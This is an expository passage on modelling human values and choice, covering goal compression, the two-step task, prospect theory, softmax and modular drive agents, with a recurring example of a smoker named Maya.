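A new goal takes up working memory, the small store of information currently in use. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) propose that people reduce this load by compressing the goal into a short rule, such as "purple images count", which can then move into long-term memory.

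In their first experiment, 54 people learned with one to four pairs of goal and non-goal images in a block. They learned less well as the number of pairs grew, even though only one pair mattered on any trial. In the second, 51 people saw eight figures, of which four were always goals. In some blocks a single feature identified the goals, such as being filled in. In others, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned better when one feature was enough. Repetition alone can't explain this, because each goal appeared equally often in both kinds of block.

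The experimenters set all these goals, so the result may not apply to goals people set for themselves. If it does, "no cigarettes" should be easier for Maya to keep than "no cigarettes unless it has been a terrible day", because she can recognise a breach without thinking. Molinaro and Collins also connect compression with a problem philosophers call value capture, in which a simple measure displaces the richer value it stood for. Maya might start out wanting to play well and end up counting her hours of practice instead.

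### Three routes to a new reward

The oldest explanation of how something neutral becomes an end is association. Rigoli describes an experiment in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar. The experimenters then paired the sugar with a drug that made the rats sick, so they no longer wanted the sugar. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end, and that its stored value had entered the reward function the rats used to make decisions.

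A builder doesn't have to accept that conclusion. Temporal-difference learning explained why Maya's oven timer kept its value of 7.5 after she had eaten, without a new entry in her reward function. A permanent entry would keep the cue attractive for ever, whereas a learned value can fade. Rigoli reports that such cues stop motivating choices after enough presentations without reward, which favours treating their value as learned, although some of it may return in a new setting.

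Abstract ends are harder to explain by association. Rigoli suggests, though nobody has tested it, that someone whose family approved of going to services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying parents might infer what these have in common and start to value "respecting tradition" in general.

People may also adopt an end by seeing others pursue it, but most of the evidence has another explanation. For example, after people choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones on someone else's behalf, their own choices drift towards that person's, but that person's feedback may have acted as approval. Rigoli's best case is a 2008 study of children aged three to five. At first, receiving a plastic disc for correct answers did not improve their performance. It did after they watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them. The children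 had never seen a disc exchanged for anything, so imitation is a good explanation. But they may also have taken the discs as a sign that an adult was pleased, which would make this a case of approval.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated a third route, in which a learner builds an internal copy of a caregiver's approval. Their agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. Each step forward costs it 0.045, and a caregiver gives it 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stops going to the green square, since walking now brings only costs. The other agent has also trained a network to predict the caregiver's rewards, and its utility is

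$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where $R_e$ is the reward from the environment, $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward and $R_i$ is the network's prediction of it. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It also went on learning in grids with more obstacles than it had met during training. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent whenever a second agent reached the green square, which was possible only if the first moved a boulder out of the way. The first agent kept helping after the caregiver had gone.

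When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to walk in loops that scored well on its internal reward, and it reached the green square less often. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that a caregiver who praised the agent for lifting the boulder, rather than for the other agent's success, would teach it to value moving boulders. A child praised for saying sorry might learn to value apologies more than the other person's feelings.

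These simulations show that internalised approval could preserve a value, but not that people work this way. The persistence is partly built in, because the network stops learning when the caregiver leaves and nothing can contradict it afterwards. It does make definite predictions, and so do the other routes:

| Route | How Maya might have come to resolve against smoking | What should weaken the resolution |
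|---|---|---|
| Association | She had a frightening cough after a week of heavy smoking | Smoking for months with no ill effects |
| Imitation | A friend she admires gave up | Possibly seeing that friend start again |
| Internalised approval | Her parents praised her for refusing cigarettes | Very little, if she learned their standards well |

Rigoli thinks it is probably impossible to know for certain which route produced a particular end in everyday life. A builder can therefore rarely work out how Maya came to her resolution, but could ask her what would make her give it up.

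### Schwartz's circle of values

Psychologists who compare values across cultures start with what people say is important to them. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published the best-known system in 1992. It arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Neighbouring values are compatible and values on opposite sides conflict, so a person who gives power a high priority will usually give universalism a low one. Schwartz and colleagues have since found roughly this pattern in more than 80 countries, and in 2012 they divided the circle into 19 narrower values.

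In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, people rate values as guiding principles in their lives. In another, they read descriptions of people in a sentence or two, such as someone who thinks it's important to help the people around them, and answer "how much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale. Some people rate everything highly, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their rating of each value. If Maya rates benevolence at 5.5 and her average is 4.5, her priority for benevolence is +1. Someone who rates every value at 5.5 has a priority of 0 for each.

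Arranging the ten values in a circle allows more predictions than treating them as separate scores. If giving to charity has a correlation of 0.3 with universalism, its correlations with the other values should fall with distance around the circle, reaching about −0.3 on the opposite side.

The scores predict behaviour better for some values than for others. In 2003 Anat Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they did things that express them, as reported by the people themselves and, in some of the studies, by partners or peers. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behaviour. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only weakly. Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social pressure makes nearly everyone do some of the things that express the last four values, whatever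 their priorities. Even a correlation of 0.3 would account for only 9% of the variation in behaviour between people, so Maya's score for benevolence would be little help in predicting whether she phones her friend tonight.

In a value model, these scores look most like weights. A high priority for benevolence might mean that other people's relief counts for more in Maya's sympathy reward. But the questionnaire doesn't specify which event produces the reward, and a priority of +1 doesn't determine whether the call is worth 3 or 5. The scores may also describe Maya's choices without influencing them. She might have noticed that she usually helps, and therefore say that helping matters to her.

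A score represents a real weight only if changing the value changes what Maya does. In 2009 Gregory Maio and colleagues reported that reminding people of achievement made them work harder at a puzzle but help others less, as Schwartz's circle predicts. Many experiments with such reminders have failed to replicate, so this is weak support. Until there is better evidence, a builder could use Schwartz's scores as a first guess at Maya's weights and replace them as data on her choices comes in. The first guess should stay useful for years, since Rigoli cites evidence that people acquire most of their ethical values when young and largely keep them.

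### Moral intuition and its critics

Schwartz's scores come from deliberate answers, but people often make moral judgements before deliberating. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that a moral judgement usually begins as a quick feeling that something is right or wrong, and that reasoning mostly comes later, to justify it. His main evidence was "moral dumbfounding". Participants read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, with contraception, and come to no harm. Many condemned it, and continued to do so after an interviewer had answered each of their reasons, even though they couldn't explain why.

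Haidt and colleagues later proposed that these intuitions rest on a few innate foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Culture then develops some of them more than others. This theory adds reward terms to the model. If considering a betrayal feels bad, the model needs a negative reward that arrives as soon as Maya thinks of it. The foundations would be candidates for the list of innate rewards, and a person's scores on the questionnaire that measures them would be estimates of their weights. However, care overlaps with the sympathy reward, so a builder who included both would count Maya's concern for her friend twice.

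Critics have attacked each part of this account:

- Edward Royzman and colleagues reported in 2015 that many participants simply didn't believe that the siblings would come to no harm. Their condemnation then had a reason after all, and few people were truly dumbfounded.
- Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined experiments in which an unrelated source of disgust, such as a bad smell, was supposed to make moral judgements harsher. The average effect was only 0.11 standard deviations, and it disappeared when they corrected for unpublished results.
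- Kurt Gray and colleagues argue that there is one foundation, perceived harm, and that people who condemn impure or disloyal acts see victims where others don't.
- David Pizarro and Paul Bloom replied to Haidt that reasoning can shape later intuitions, because people choose what to think about and which situations to enter.

Gray's objection matters most for the list of rewards. If Gray is right, the model needs a single term for harm, and moral disagreements come largely from different beliefs about who gets hurt. Gray's theory also predicts that people will stop disapproving of an act once they are convinced it has no victim, while under Haidt's theory they may still disapprove.

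Pizarro and Bloom's point applies to Maya. Paul Rozin and Leher Singh found in 1999 that Americans who condemned smoking on moral grounds also tended to find it disgusting. The correlation doesn't show which came first, but a conviction reached by reasoning may gradually come to trigger an older reaction such as disgust. Maya may have to reason through her resolution tonight, but in ten years she may feel revulsion immediately.

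### A resolution against a craving

Suppose Maya, thinking it over in the morning, gives smoking an endorsed value of −4. An endorsed value is how much a person approves of something on reflection, so it can differ from both the pull of the cigarette and the pleasure of smoking it. On a tense evening, the pull is 6, and phoning her friend is worth 5. If the endorsed value counts in full, the cigarette is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so she phones her friend instead.

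She sometimes smokes on such evenings, so the sum can't always work out this way. Let $w$ be the weight of her resolution at the moment of choice. The cigarette is then worth $6 - 4w$, which falls below 5 only if $w$ is greater than 0.25. So she can resist even when the resolution has less than its full weight, but not when she has almost forgotten it. That is more likely if the rule is complicated, or if her friend's news has taken up her working memory. The −4 must also include any guilt or imagined disapproval behind the resolution, since adding those separately would count them twice.

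The two accounts of goals predict different behaviour after a lapse. Suppose Maya forgets her resolution, smokes one cigarette that leaves her as tense as before, and then remembers. If her goal is a setpoint, a second cigarette takes her further from it. The added penalty is 4, or about 6 if distance grows as steeply as in the drive equation, so she stops. If her goal is all or nothing, as in Molinaro and Collins's model, she has already failed for tonight. The second cigarette carries no penalty, so its full pull of 6 beats the call and she smokes again. The psychologist Alan Marlatt described this pattern in people trying to give up alcohol or tobacco, and called it the abstinence violation effect. A record of what Maya does after a first cigarette would help a builder decide which kind of goal to give her.

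## Turning values into choices

Until now, Maya has always taken the option with the highest value. If the cigarette was worth 6 and the call 5, she smoked. Real people are less consistent, even when their options haven't changed, so the model needs a rule that turns values into probabilities.

### The softmax rule

Under the softmax rule, the usual choice, the probability of picking option $i$ is

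$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta V_j}}$$

where $V_i$ is the option's value and $\beta$ is the person's sensitivity to differences in value. On a tense evening when Maya has forgotten her resolution, the rule gives:

| Sensitivity $\beta$ | Cigarette (6) | Call (5) | Piano (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.01% |

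If she remembers her resolution and gives it full weight, the cigarette's value falls to 2. With $\beta = 1$ she would still smoke on about 4% of such evenings, so one lapse needn't mean that her values have changed.

The rule adds only one parameter, $\beta$, but choices alone can't separate it from the unit of value. Doubling every value and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities the same, so the builder has to fix the unit first, such as by setting the value of the call at 5. A low $\beta$ can also result from something missing in the model. If the builder leaves out Maya's tension, her choices will look more random than they are.

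The rule can fail when options resemble each other. Suppose Maya has a second packet, of another brand that tempts her just as much. Softmax treats it as a separate option, so with $\beta = 1$ her predicted chance of smoking rises from 71% to 83%. If she smokes no more often than before, the builder should treat the two packets as one option.

### Pavlovian responses, habits and planning

Psychologists usually distinguish three controllers that can each select an action. The Pavlovian controller produces innate responses to cues, such as approaching a sign of something good and freezing or backing away from a threat. Maya had to learn what the packet predicts, but leaning towards it is innate. The habit controller repeats what has worked before in the same situation. The planning controller uses knowledge of how the world works to predict the result of each action. If Maya knows her tobacconist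 has moved, planning sends her to the new address, but habit may still take her to the old one.

Pavlovian responses can be rigid. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in front of a food cup that moved away at twice their speed when they walked towards it and came closer when they walked away. The chicks kept chasing it, though an animal that chose actions by their results should have learned to turn round. Innate caution can still be useful, because learning what is dangerous by trial and error may cause injury. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, identifies a trade-off between safety and efficiency in learners that combine several value functions. A builder can represent the Pavlovian controller with one extra parameter, a bonus for approaching attractive cues. The bonus is wrong if Maya easily learns to get what she wants by moving away from it.

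Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that people act on habit or planning depending on which has the less uncertain estimate. In a new flat, Maya has no experience to form habits from, so she plans. After years there, her habits are based on thousands of trials, while a long plan can still go wrong at every step, so she relies on habit. People may also plan more when planning is worth the effort. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When models matter* that the demands of the environment guide the balance between habit and planning.

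### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the best-known test for separating habit from planning. Seventeen adults each completed 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own pair of options 70% of the time and to the other character's pair 30% of the time. They then chose an option from the pair they reached and either won money or didn't. The chance of winning with each of the four final options drifted between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning.

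The most informative trials are those in which character A leads to B's usual pair and the participant wins. A habit learner will choose A again because A came before the win, while a planner will switch to B because B is more likely to lead back to the winning pair.

Suppose the best option in each pair was worth 0.5, and the win raises the one in B's pair to 0.7. The planner now values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. The habit learner has raised A's stored value to, say, 0.75 and left B at 0.5. Daw and colleagues combined the two estimates,

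$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{plan}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{habit}}$$

and put the result into a softmax rule. The median $w$ across participants was 0.39, which makes A worth 0.68 and B worth 0.55. At the median sensitivity of 5.19, this person would repeat A 65% of the time. The model also includes stickiness, a bonus for repeating the last choice whether or not it paid. The median bonus of 0.11 raises the probability to 77%.

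Participants' choices showed both habit and planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual pair, as planning predicts. The first effect was reliable in 14 of the 17 participants and the second in 10.

In brain scans, prediction errors in the ventral striatum reflected the values from both habit and planning, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Daw and colleagues had expected them to reflect habit alone. They suggest that planning may help to train habits. If Maya works out once that phoning from the balcony keeps her away from the packet, she may later go to the balcony without thinking about it.

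The full model has seven parameters: $w$, stickiness, two sensitivities, two learning rates, and one for how directly the final win affects the value of the first choice. Later work gives several reasons not to predict Maya's smoking from a laboratory measurement of her $w$.

People may plan with a mistaken idea of the task. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task*, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare replaced the usual abstract instructions with a story containing physical causes and effects, and all signs of habit learning disappeared. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they showed that planners with the wrong model can look like a mixture of planners and habit learners. Conversely, in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), they found that small changes in the task's design can make a pure habit learner show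 the pattern usually taken as evidence of planning.

Participants also have little reason to plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that planning earned people almost nothing extra in the original version of the task. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), neither patients with brain damage nor healthy controls showed evidence of planning on the task, although a more complex board game revealed planning problems in the patients.

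In *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026) found a problem with using the two-step task to study compulsion. They reanalysed a large dataset in which people with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts had seemed to plan less. These people more often switched to the other character after a usual transition and a win, which neither habit nor planning would lead them to do. The researchers then simulated people who differed only in how often they did this, and fitted the standard model to their choices. In 86% of the simulated datasets, the fitted model linked compulsion to planning, even though planning had not varied. Peter Dayan co-wrote both this paper and the 2011 paper that introduced the task.

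The score may also be a poor indicator of addiction. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) found no significant relationship between people's planning weight and the severity of their alcohol use disorder. A test involving Maya's own cigarettes would be more useful than a $w$ measured with Tibetan characters.

### Habits without values

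In the two-step model, a habit is a stored value. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, argue that habits store no values at all, and that an action becomes habitual simply because a person repeats it. A simple version of their rule is

$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha_H\,[\,c(a) - H(a)\,]$$

where $H(a)$ is the strength of the habit, $\alpha_H$ is its learning rate, and $c(a)$ is 1 if the person has just taken action $a$ and 0 if the person did something else. With a learning rate of 0.1, twenty after-dinner cigarettes in a row would bring Maya's habit to a strength of 0.88, however much or little she enjoyed them. Something else has to make her repeat the action at first, such as planning or nicotine's reward.

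Suppose somebody replaces her cigarettes with a kind that gives her no reward, and tells her so:

| If this controls her smoking | First evening | After thirty more cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | She loses interest at once | She would have stopped long before |
| A habit that stores value | She smokes as before | The habit has faded |
| A habit without values | She smokes as before | The habit is at least as strong |

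Recent evidence supports a role for repetition. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) found that people learned habitual sequences through repetition alone, and *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) found that repeating actions weakened goal-directed control. The brain may also have a signal dedicated to repetition. According to Technology Networks' *Why Do We Keep Doing Things That Don't Feel Rewarding*, researchers at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre have identified a second dopamine system that reinforces repeated actions whatever their outcome.

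Repetition doesn't explain everything that people learn from rewards. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) combined neural networks with interpretable models to analyse a large set of human choices. They found that a good model needs flexible memories of past events, and they questioned all models that adjust a single stored value a little at a time. So if a model of habit that stores values fits poorly, that isn't automatically evidence for a model of habit without values.

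A value-free habit adds two parameters to the model, its learning rate and its weight in the final choice. Including it would change what an observer could infer from Maya's record. Three hundred after-dinner cigarettes would mostly reflect her habit of smoking after dinner. To learn how much she valued the cigarettes, the observer would have to look at her first weeks of smoking, or at evenings when something interrupted the routine.

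### Prospect theory

Options with uncertain outcomes need a further rule. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of gaining or losing an amount $x$ as

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses}\end{cases}$$

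The exponent makes each extra franc matter slightly less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. People also distort probabilities. A probability $p$ receives the weight

$$d(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\left(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\right)^{1/c}}$$

where $c$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain then counts as 5.5%, and a 99% chance as only 91%.

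Imagine that Maya can toss a coin to win 150 francs or lose 100. On average she would gain 25 francs. By the formulas, winning has a value of 82.2 and a weight of 0.421, and losing has a value of −129.5 and a weight of 0.454. The gamble is worth

$$0.421 \times 82.2 - 0.454 \times 129.5 = -24.2$$

so she should refuse. The prize would have to be about 274 francs before she was indifferent.

She takes more risks when she faces losses. If she must either lose 50 francs for certain or toss a coin to lose 100 francs or nothing, she values the certain loss at −70.4 and the coin toss at −58.8, so she chooses the coin toss.

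The theory has five parameters, because the two exponents are separate though their estimates were equal. It also needs a reference point, which the builder must choose. If describing the same final outcomes as gains or as losses never changes what Maya does, the reference point should not be in her model. The 1992 estimates are medians from 25 graduate students, so they are only starting values for anyone else.

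The qualitative patterns have held up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated 94% of the results, though some effects were weaker. The size of loss aversion has held up too. In 2024, Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates and found an average of about 1.96. With that value, Maya would still refuse the first coin toss.

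In these experiments, researchers mostly told participants the odds, but Maya has learned from experience how often her friend answers the phone. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn odds this way tend to give rare events too little weight instead of too much. A builder who applied the 1992 weights to Maya's everyday choices could therefore make the model overweight rare events that she underweights.

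### Theories of choice against machine learning

Much larger datasets have shown that prospect theory's formulas leave out some of what affects people's choices. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection of more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems. Joshua Peterson and colleagues used this kind of data in 2021 to compare theories of choice with neural networks. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that an unconstrained network given the entire dataset consistently beat every existing psychological theory.

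The best networks allowed one gamble to affect how a person valued the other, which prospect theory doesn't. Peterson and colleagues then built a more interpretable model that switches between two value functions and two probability-weighting functions depending on the problem. This model keeps much of prospect theory and predicted choices almost as well as the unconstrained network.

Theory is still valuable when data are scarce. Bourgin and colleagues trained networks first on choices simulated from psychological theories and then on real choices, which reduced the amount of human data the networks needed. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes an open tournament in which the best predictions came from machine learning that included behavioural theories among its inputs. The most useful theories in the tournament drew on basic properties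 of learning and were quite different from mainstream theories of departures from rational choice.

Maya will never answer 13,000 questions about gambles, so a builder modeling one person like her should probably start with a few theoretical parameters and add flexibility only where the model's errors have a pattern. If the value she places on an option keeps changing with the other options available, a fixed value function is wrong.

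### Is there one scale for everything?

Softmax can compare the value of a cigarette with the value of a phone call only if both are on the same scale. Neuroeconomists, who study how the brain makes economic choices, call such a scale a common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) reviews evidence that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, reflects how much people value money, tastes, smells, attractive faces and natural scenes. In one study, activity in part of this area tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces.

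Experiments that interfere with the brain give less consistent results. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites electrical stimulation as evidence that values in the orbitofrontal cortex help to cause choices. But according to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), studies that damaged or silenced the region have produced conflicting results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports one of the negative results. Dopamine neurons may signal both overall value and the value of specific rewards. Their activity reflected overall value in the data that the *Reward Bases* model was built to explain, but *Reward Bases* also reports that some of the neurons responded most to cues for food and others to cues for fluids.

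Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may usually choose without computing such values. A neuron that fires more for better options could be tracking attention, vigour or the identity of the reward, all of which correlate with value. Some neurons' responses also depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment on monkeys, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This looks like the result of a comparison, whereas a value in a common currency should be an input to the comparison.

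Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent amounts on one scale, a new combination of two 0.05 ml juice offers should produce the same response as a single 0.10 ml offer. They knew of no experiment that had checked this.

People can also choose without adding up the total value of each option. Maya could compare two flats on rent alone and look at size only if the rents were close. Rules like this reproduce many of the patterns that motivated prospect theory. They can also produce circular preferences, which no set of fixed values can produce.

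Hayden and Niv instead favour learning actions directly. In an actor-critic model, the critic estimates the value of the situation, and the actor makes an action more likely after a positive prediction error and less likely after a negative one. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses well, but nobody could recover the values from these strengths, since the fourth action has a strength of 0 even though it brings as much juice as the third.

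In a 2015 experiment, people learned separately about a pair of options that sometimes gave rewards and a pair that sometimes gave punishments. When they later chose between the worse option from the rewarding pair and the better option from the punishing pair, they tended to pick the punishing one. An actor would do this because it had learned to prefer that option within its pair. Hayden and Niv take the result as evidence against value learning, but value learning with range rescaling could also explain it. The result counts against a single absolute scale of value, which a builder can abandon without giving up values.

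A builder who only wants to predict choices can use a common scale even if the brain doesn't. Hayden and Niv recall Milton Friedman's comparison with a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if doing geometry. A common scale also needs fewer numbers, since comparing four options takes three differences in value instead of a separate preference for each of the six pairs. These differences can be used to predict new choices. With $\beta = 1$, if Maya picks the cigarette over the call 73% of the time and the call over the piano 88% of the time, she should pick the cigarette over the piano 95% of the time. If she picks the piano half the time instead, a single scale doesn't fit her choices.

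### Modules that compete

The model could also keep Maya's needs separate until she acts. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two artificial agents that moved around a grid with four resources to keep four bodily variables near their setpoints. One agent learned from a single reward, the fall in its total drive. The other had four modules, each learning from one need, and took the action with the highest sum of the modules' values. Both had about 1.09 million adjustable numbers, so neither had an advantage in size.

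The modular agent did as well as the single agent or better, with almost none of the long period of random exploration that the single agent needed at the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's influence on behavior provided exploration for the others. When thirst determined where the agent went, the hunger module got data on parts of the grid where it would never have sent the agent.

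The researchers also fixed one of the four variables at 20, far above its setpoint of 5, halfway through training. The single agent lost control of the other three and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), Dulberg and colleagues extended the simulations to more environments and found that modular agents also coped better as the number of needs grew. They suggest this could explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

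The simulations show that a modular design can be useful, but not that people have one. The design also still needs a common currency, because adding the hunger module's value for an action to the thirst module's only makes sense if both use the same units. The common currency now applies to the values of actions instead of to rewards. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars pointed out in 2003 that a module that learns on its own may value an action as though it will also control the next one. Maya's hunger module might overvalue a walk to the kitchen because its estimate leaves out the chance that another need will determine what she does when she gets there.

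The builder therefore has to choose a rule for resolving conflicts between modules. Suppose a neighbour offers to play a duet with Maya, which is worth 4 to her need for company and 3 to her wish to improve. The cigarette is worth 6 to her craving and nothing to the other two modules. If the modules' values are added, she plays the duet, 7 to 6. If the strongest module alone determines the choice, she smokes. Separate modules require at least one weight per need. Choices like this one can test the rule for combining them. If Maya repeatedly chooses whatever serves one need best over options that serve several needs moderately well, adding the values is the wrong rule.

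## Joining the parts into one model

Rules for hunger, sympathy and craving don't yet predict what Maya will do at seven o'clock, when all three apply at once. Several researchers have proposed models of the whole system. Sotala defines values as concepts that carry feelings. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) starts from emotions that all mammals share. Beren Millidge, a computational neuroscientist who also worked on *Reward Bases*, argued in 2023 that most human values are concepts people learn through language. Steven Byrnes's model, with its steering and learning subsystems, gives the most detailed account of a single decision.

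| Model | What it specifies | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala | How concepts take on value from past rewards | Why people act against their own values |
| Sarma and Hay | Seven innate emotional systems | How strong each system is, and which one wins |
| Millidge | How language and culture shape values | The list of innate rewards |
| Byrnes | The steps from a thought to an action | The rules inside the hardwired circuits |

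None of the four includes an equation that could predict Maya's choice.

### Values as feelings, instincts or words

A learner has to recognise which situations are alike to avoid learning the value of each one separately. Sotala suggests that people form concepts partly for this purpose. A concept groups situations that led to similar rewards, and the feeling attached to the concept stores their value. The concept "playing for friends" might feel good to Maya because it covers many evenings that went well.

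Some of Sotala's evidence comes from a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games. In Space Invaders, the program represented screens of similar value in similar ways, even when they looked different. People's feelings also seem to spread back along a chain of events, as value does in temporal-difference learning. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any situation that might lead to an invitation.

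In Sotala's model, rewards include food, pain, moral intuitions and emotions. An emotion can give the same reward in situations that have nothing physical in common, such as losing a parent and losing a treasured possession. Sotala cites a simulation in which an agent with simple emotions learned faster than an ordinary agent because its emotions gave it feedback before it reached its goal. Sotala's model can represent Maya's resolution as a bad feeling about being a smoker. By Sotala's account, the model doesn't fully explain why she would smoke anyway, and it may need competing modules for short-term and long-term reward.

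Sarma and Hay divide human values into three components: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the first, they use seven systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven described as common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and a panic and grief system activated by separation. Sarma and Hay want an AI system to start with this list as a rough guess about people and refine it by inverse reinforcement learning, so that it needs fewer examples. In their illustration, a household robot works out that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it. A robot that started with care on its list would at least have considered that the family might be attached to the pet.

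Care would be a reason for Maya to phone her friend, and play might explain the piano. Hunger isn't on the list, so dinner would have to come under seeking, which also covers exploration. Sarma and Hay acknowledge leaving out a great deal of detail, but they suggest a test. Researchers could infer goals from videos of people and other mammals, then compare them. If the first component is as important as Sarma and Hay think, the two sets of goals should overlap substantially.

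Millidge relies mostly on the third component. In his account, innate rewards guide people strongly when they are hungry or in danger, but only weakly once their basic needs are met. The cortex has learned from other people's speech and behaviour which ideas belong together. The reward system marks some of these ideas as good or bad, and that value spreads to associated ideas. Someone who likes one political position can therefore come to approve of another after hearing the two together often enough, even if they have no logical connection. If Maya keeps hearing "non-smoker" alongside "healthy" and "sensible", the word may come to appeal to her before she has a reason of her own to quit.

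Millidge considers much of this speculative. It also leads to a disagreement with Byrnes, who thinks values originate in innate rewards. Byrnes argues that we can keep asking why someone cares about freedom, or about whatever freedom leads to, until we reach something that simply feels good or bad. Both could be right about different questions. A builder needs to know about Maya's culture to predict whether she admires pianists or poets, but needs an innate reward in the model to explain why admiration matters to her at all.

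### How a thought becomes an action in Byrnes's model

Suppose Maya is sitting at the table with the packet in front of her. Byrnes's model describes what happens next as a loop:

1. Her cortex generates a thought, such as "I'll smoke now". What she sees and knows limits which thoughts are possible. She can't think that she is looking at the packet if the table is empty.
2. Learned predictors score the thought. Byrnes suggests that there are hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting one signal from the steering subsystem. One might predict the effect of nicotine, and another the discomfort of being disapproved of.
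3. Hardwired circuits judge the scores, together with information about her body. They have no concept of a cigarette, but they can respond to "nicotine soon" because that prediction always reaches them in the same form. They judge the thought good or bad overall, and may also trigger reactions such as a release of stress hormones.
4. If the judgement is good, the thought persists and can start her hand moving. If it is bad, the cortex drops the thought and tries another.

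The predictors then learn from the signals that actually arrive, and the cortex learns to generate thoughts that the circuits will judge well.

In step 3, the circuits can accept the learned estimate of how good a thought is or override it. Byrnes thinks they overrode it in the salt experiment.

Maya compares her options partly one after another. She thinks of smoking and then of phoning, and the thought to which the circuits assign a lower value tends to fade. She can't choose an option that never comes to mind, however much she would have preferred it.

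Byrnes argues that a person's deeper wishes and cruder urges both ultimately come from innate rewards, contrary to the common picture that the wishes come from the cortex and the urges from the brainstem. For someone on hunger strike, this applies to both the wish for food and the wish for freedom. The wish for freedom has an advantage in planning, because a plan about oneself brings to mind how one would look to other people, which produces an approval reward. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes this reward as something all humans have, arguably except some sociopaths. Maya's resolution may therefore draw on the same reward as her wish to be a good friend.

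### An explicit model

The nearest published equations to steps 2 and 3 come from *Reward Bases*:

$$r = \sum_i m_i\, r_i \qquad\qquad V = \sum_i m_i\, V_i$$

Here $r_i$ is one kind of reward, such as food, and $V_i$ is the value the learner has stored for that kind alone. The weight $m_i$ is the current need for it. As long as the weights stay the same, the total is what an ordinary temporal-difference learner would have learned. The direct evidence from neurons is thin, since it comes from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. Seven of them responded differently to value depending on whether the reward was juice or banana.

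A builder can extend these equations to all of Maya's motives. The pull of an option $a$ is then

$$W(a) = \sum_k m_k\,\big[\,\kappa_k\, r_k(a) + \gamma_k V_k(a)\,\big]$$

and the softmax rule turns the pulls into probabilities.

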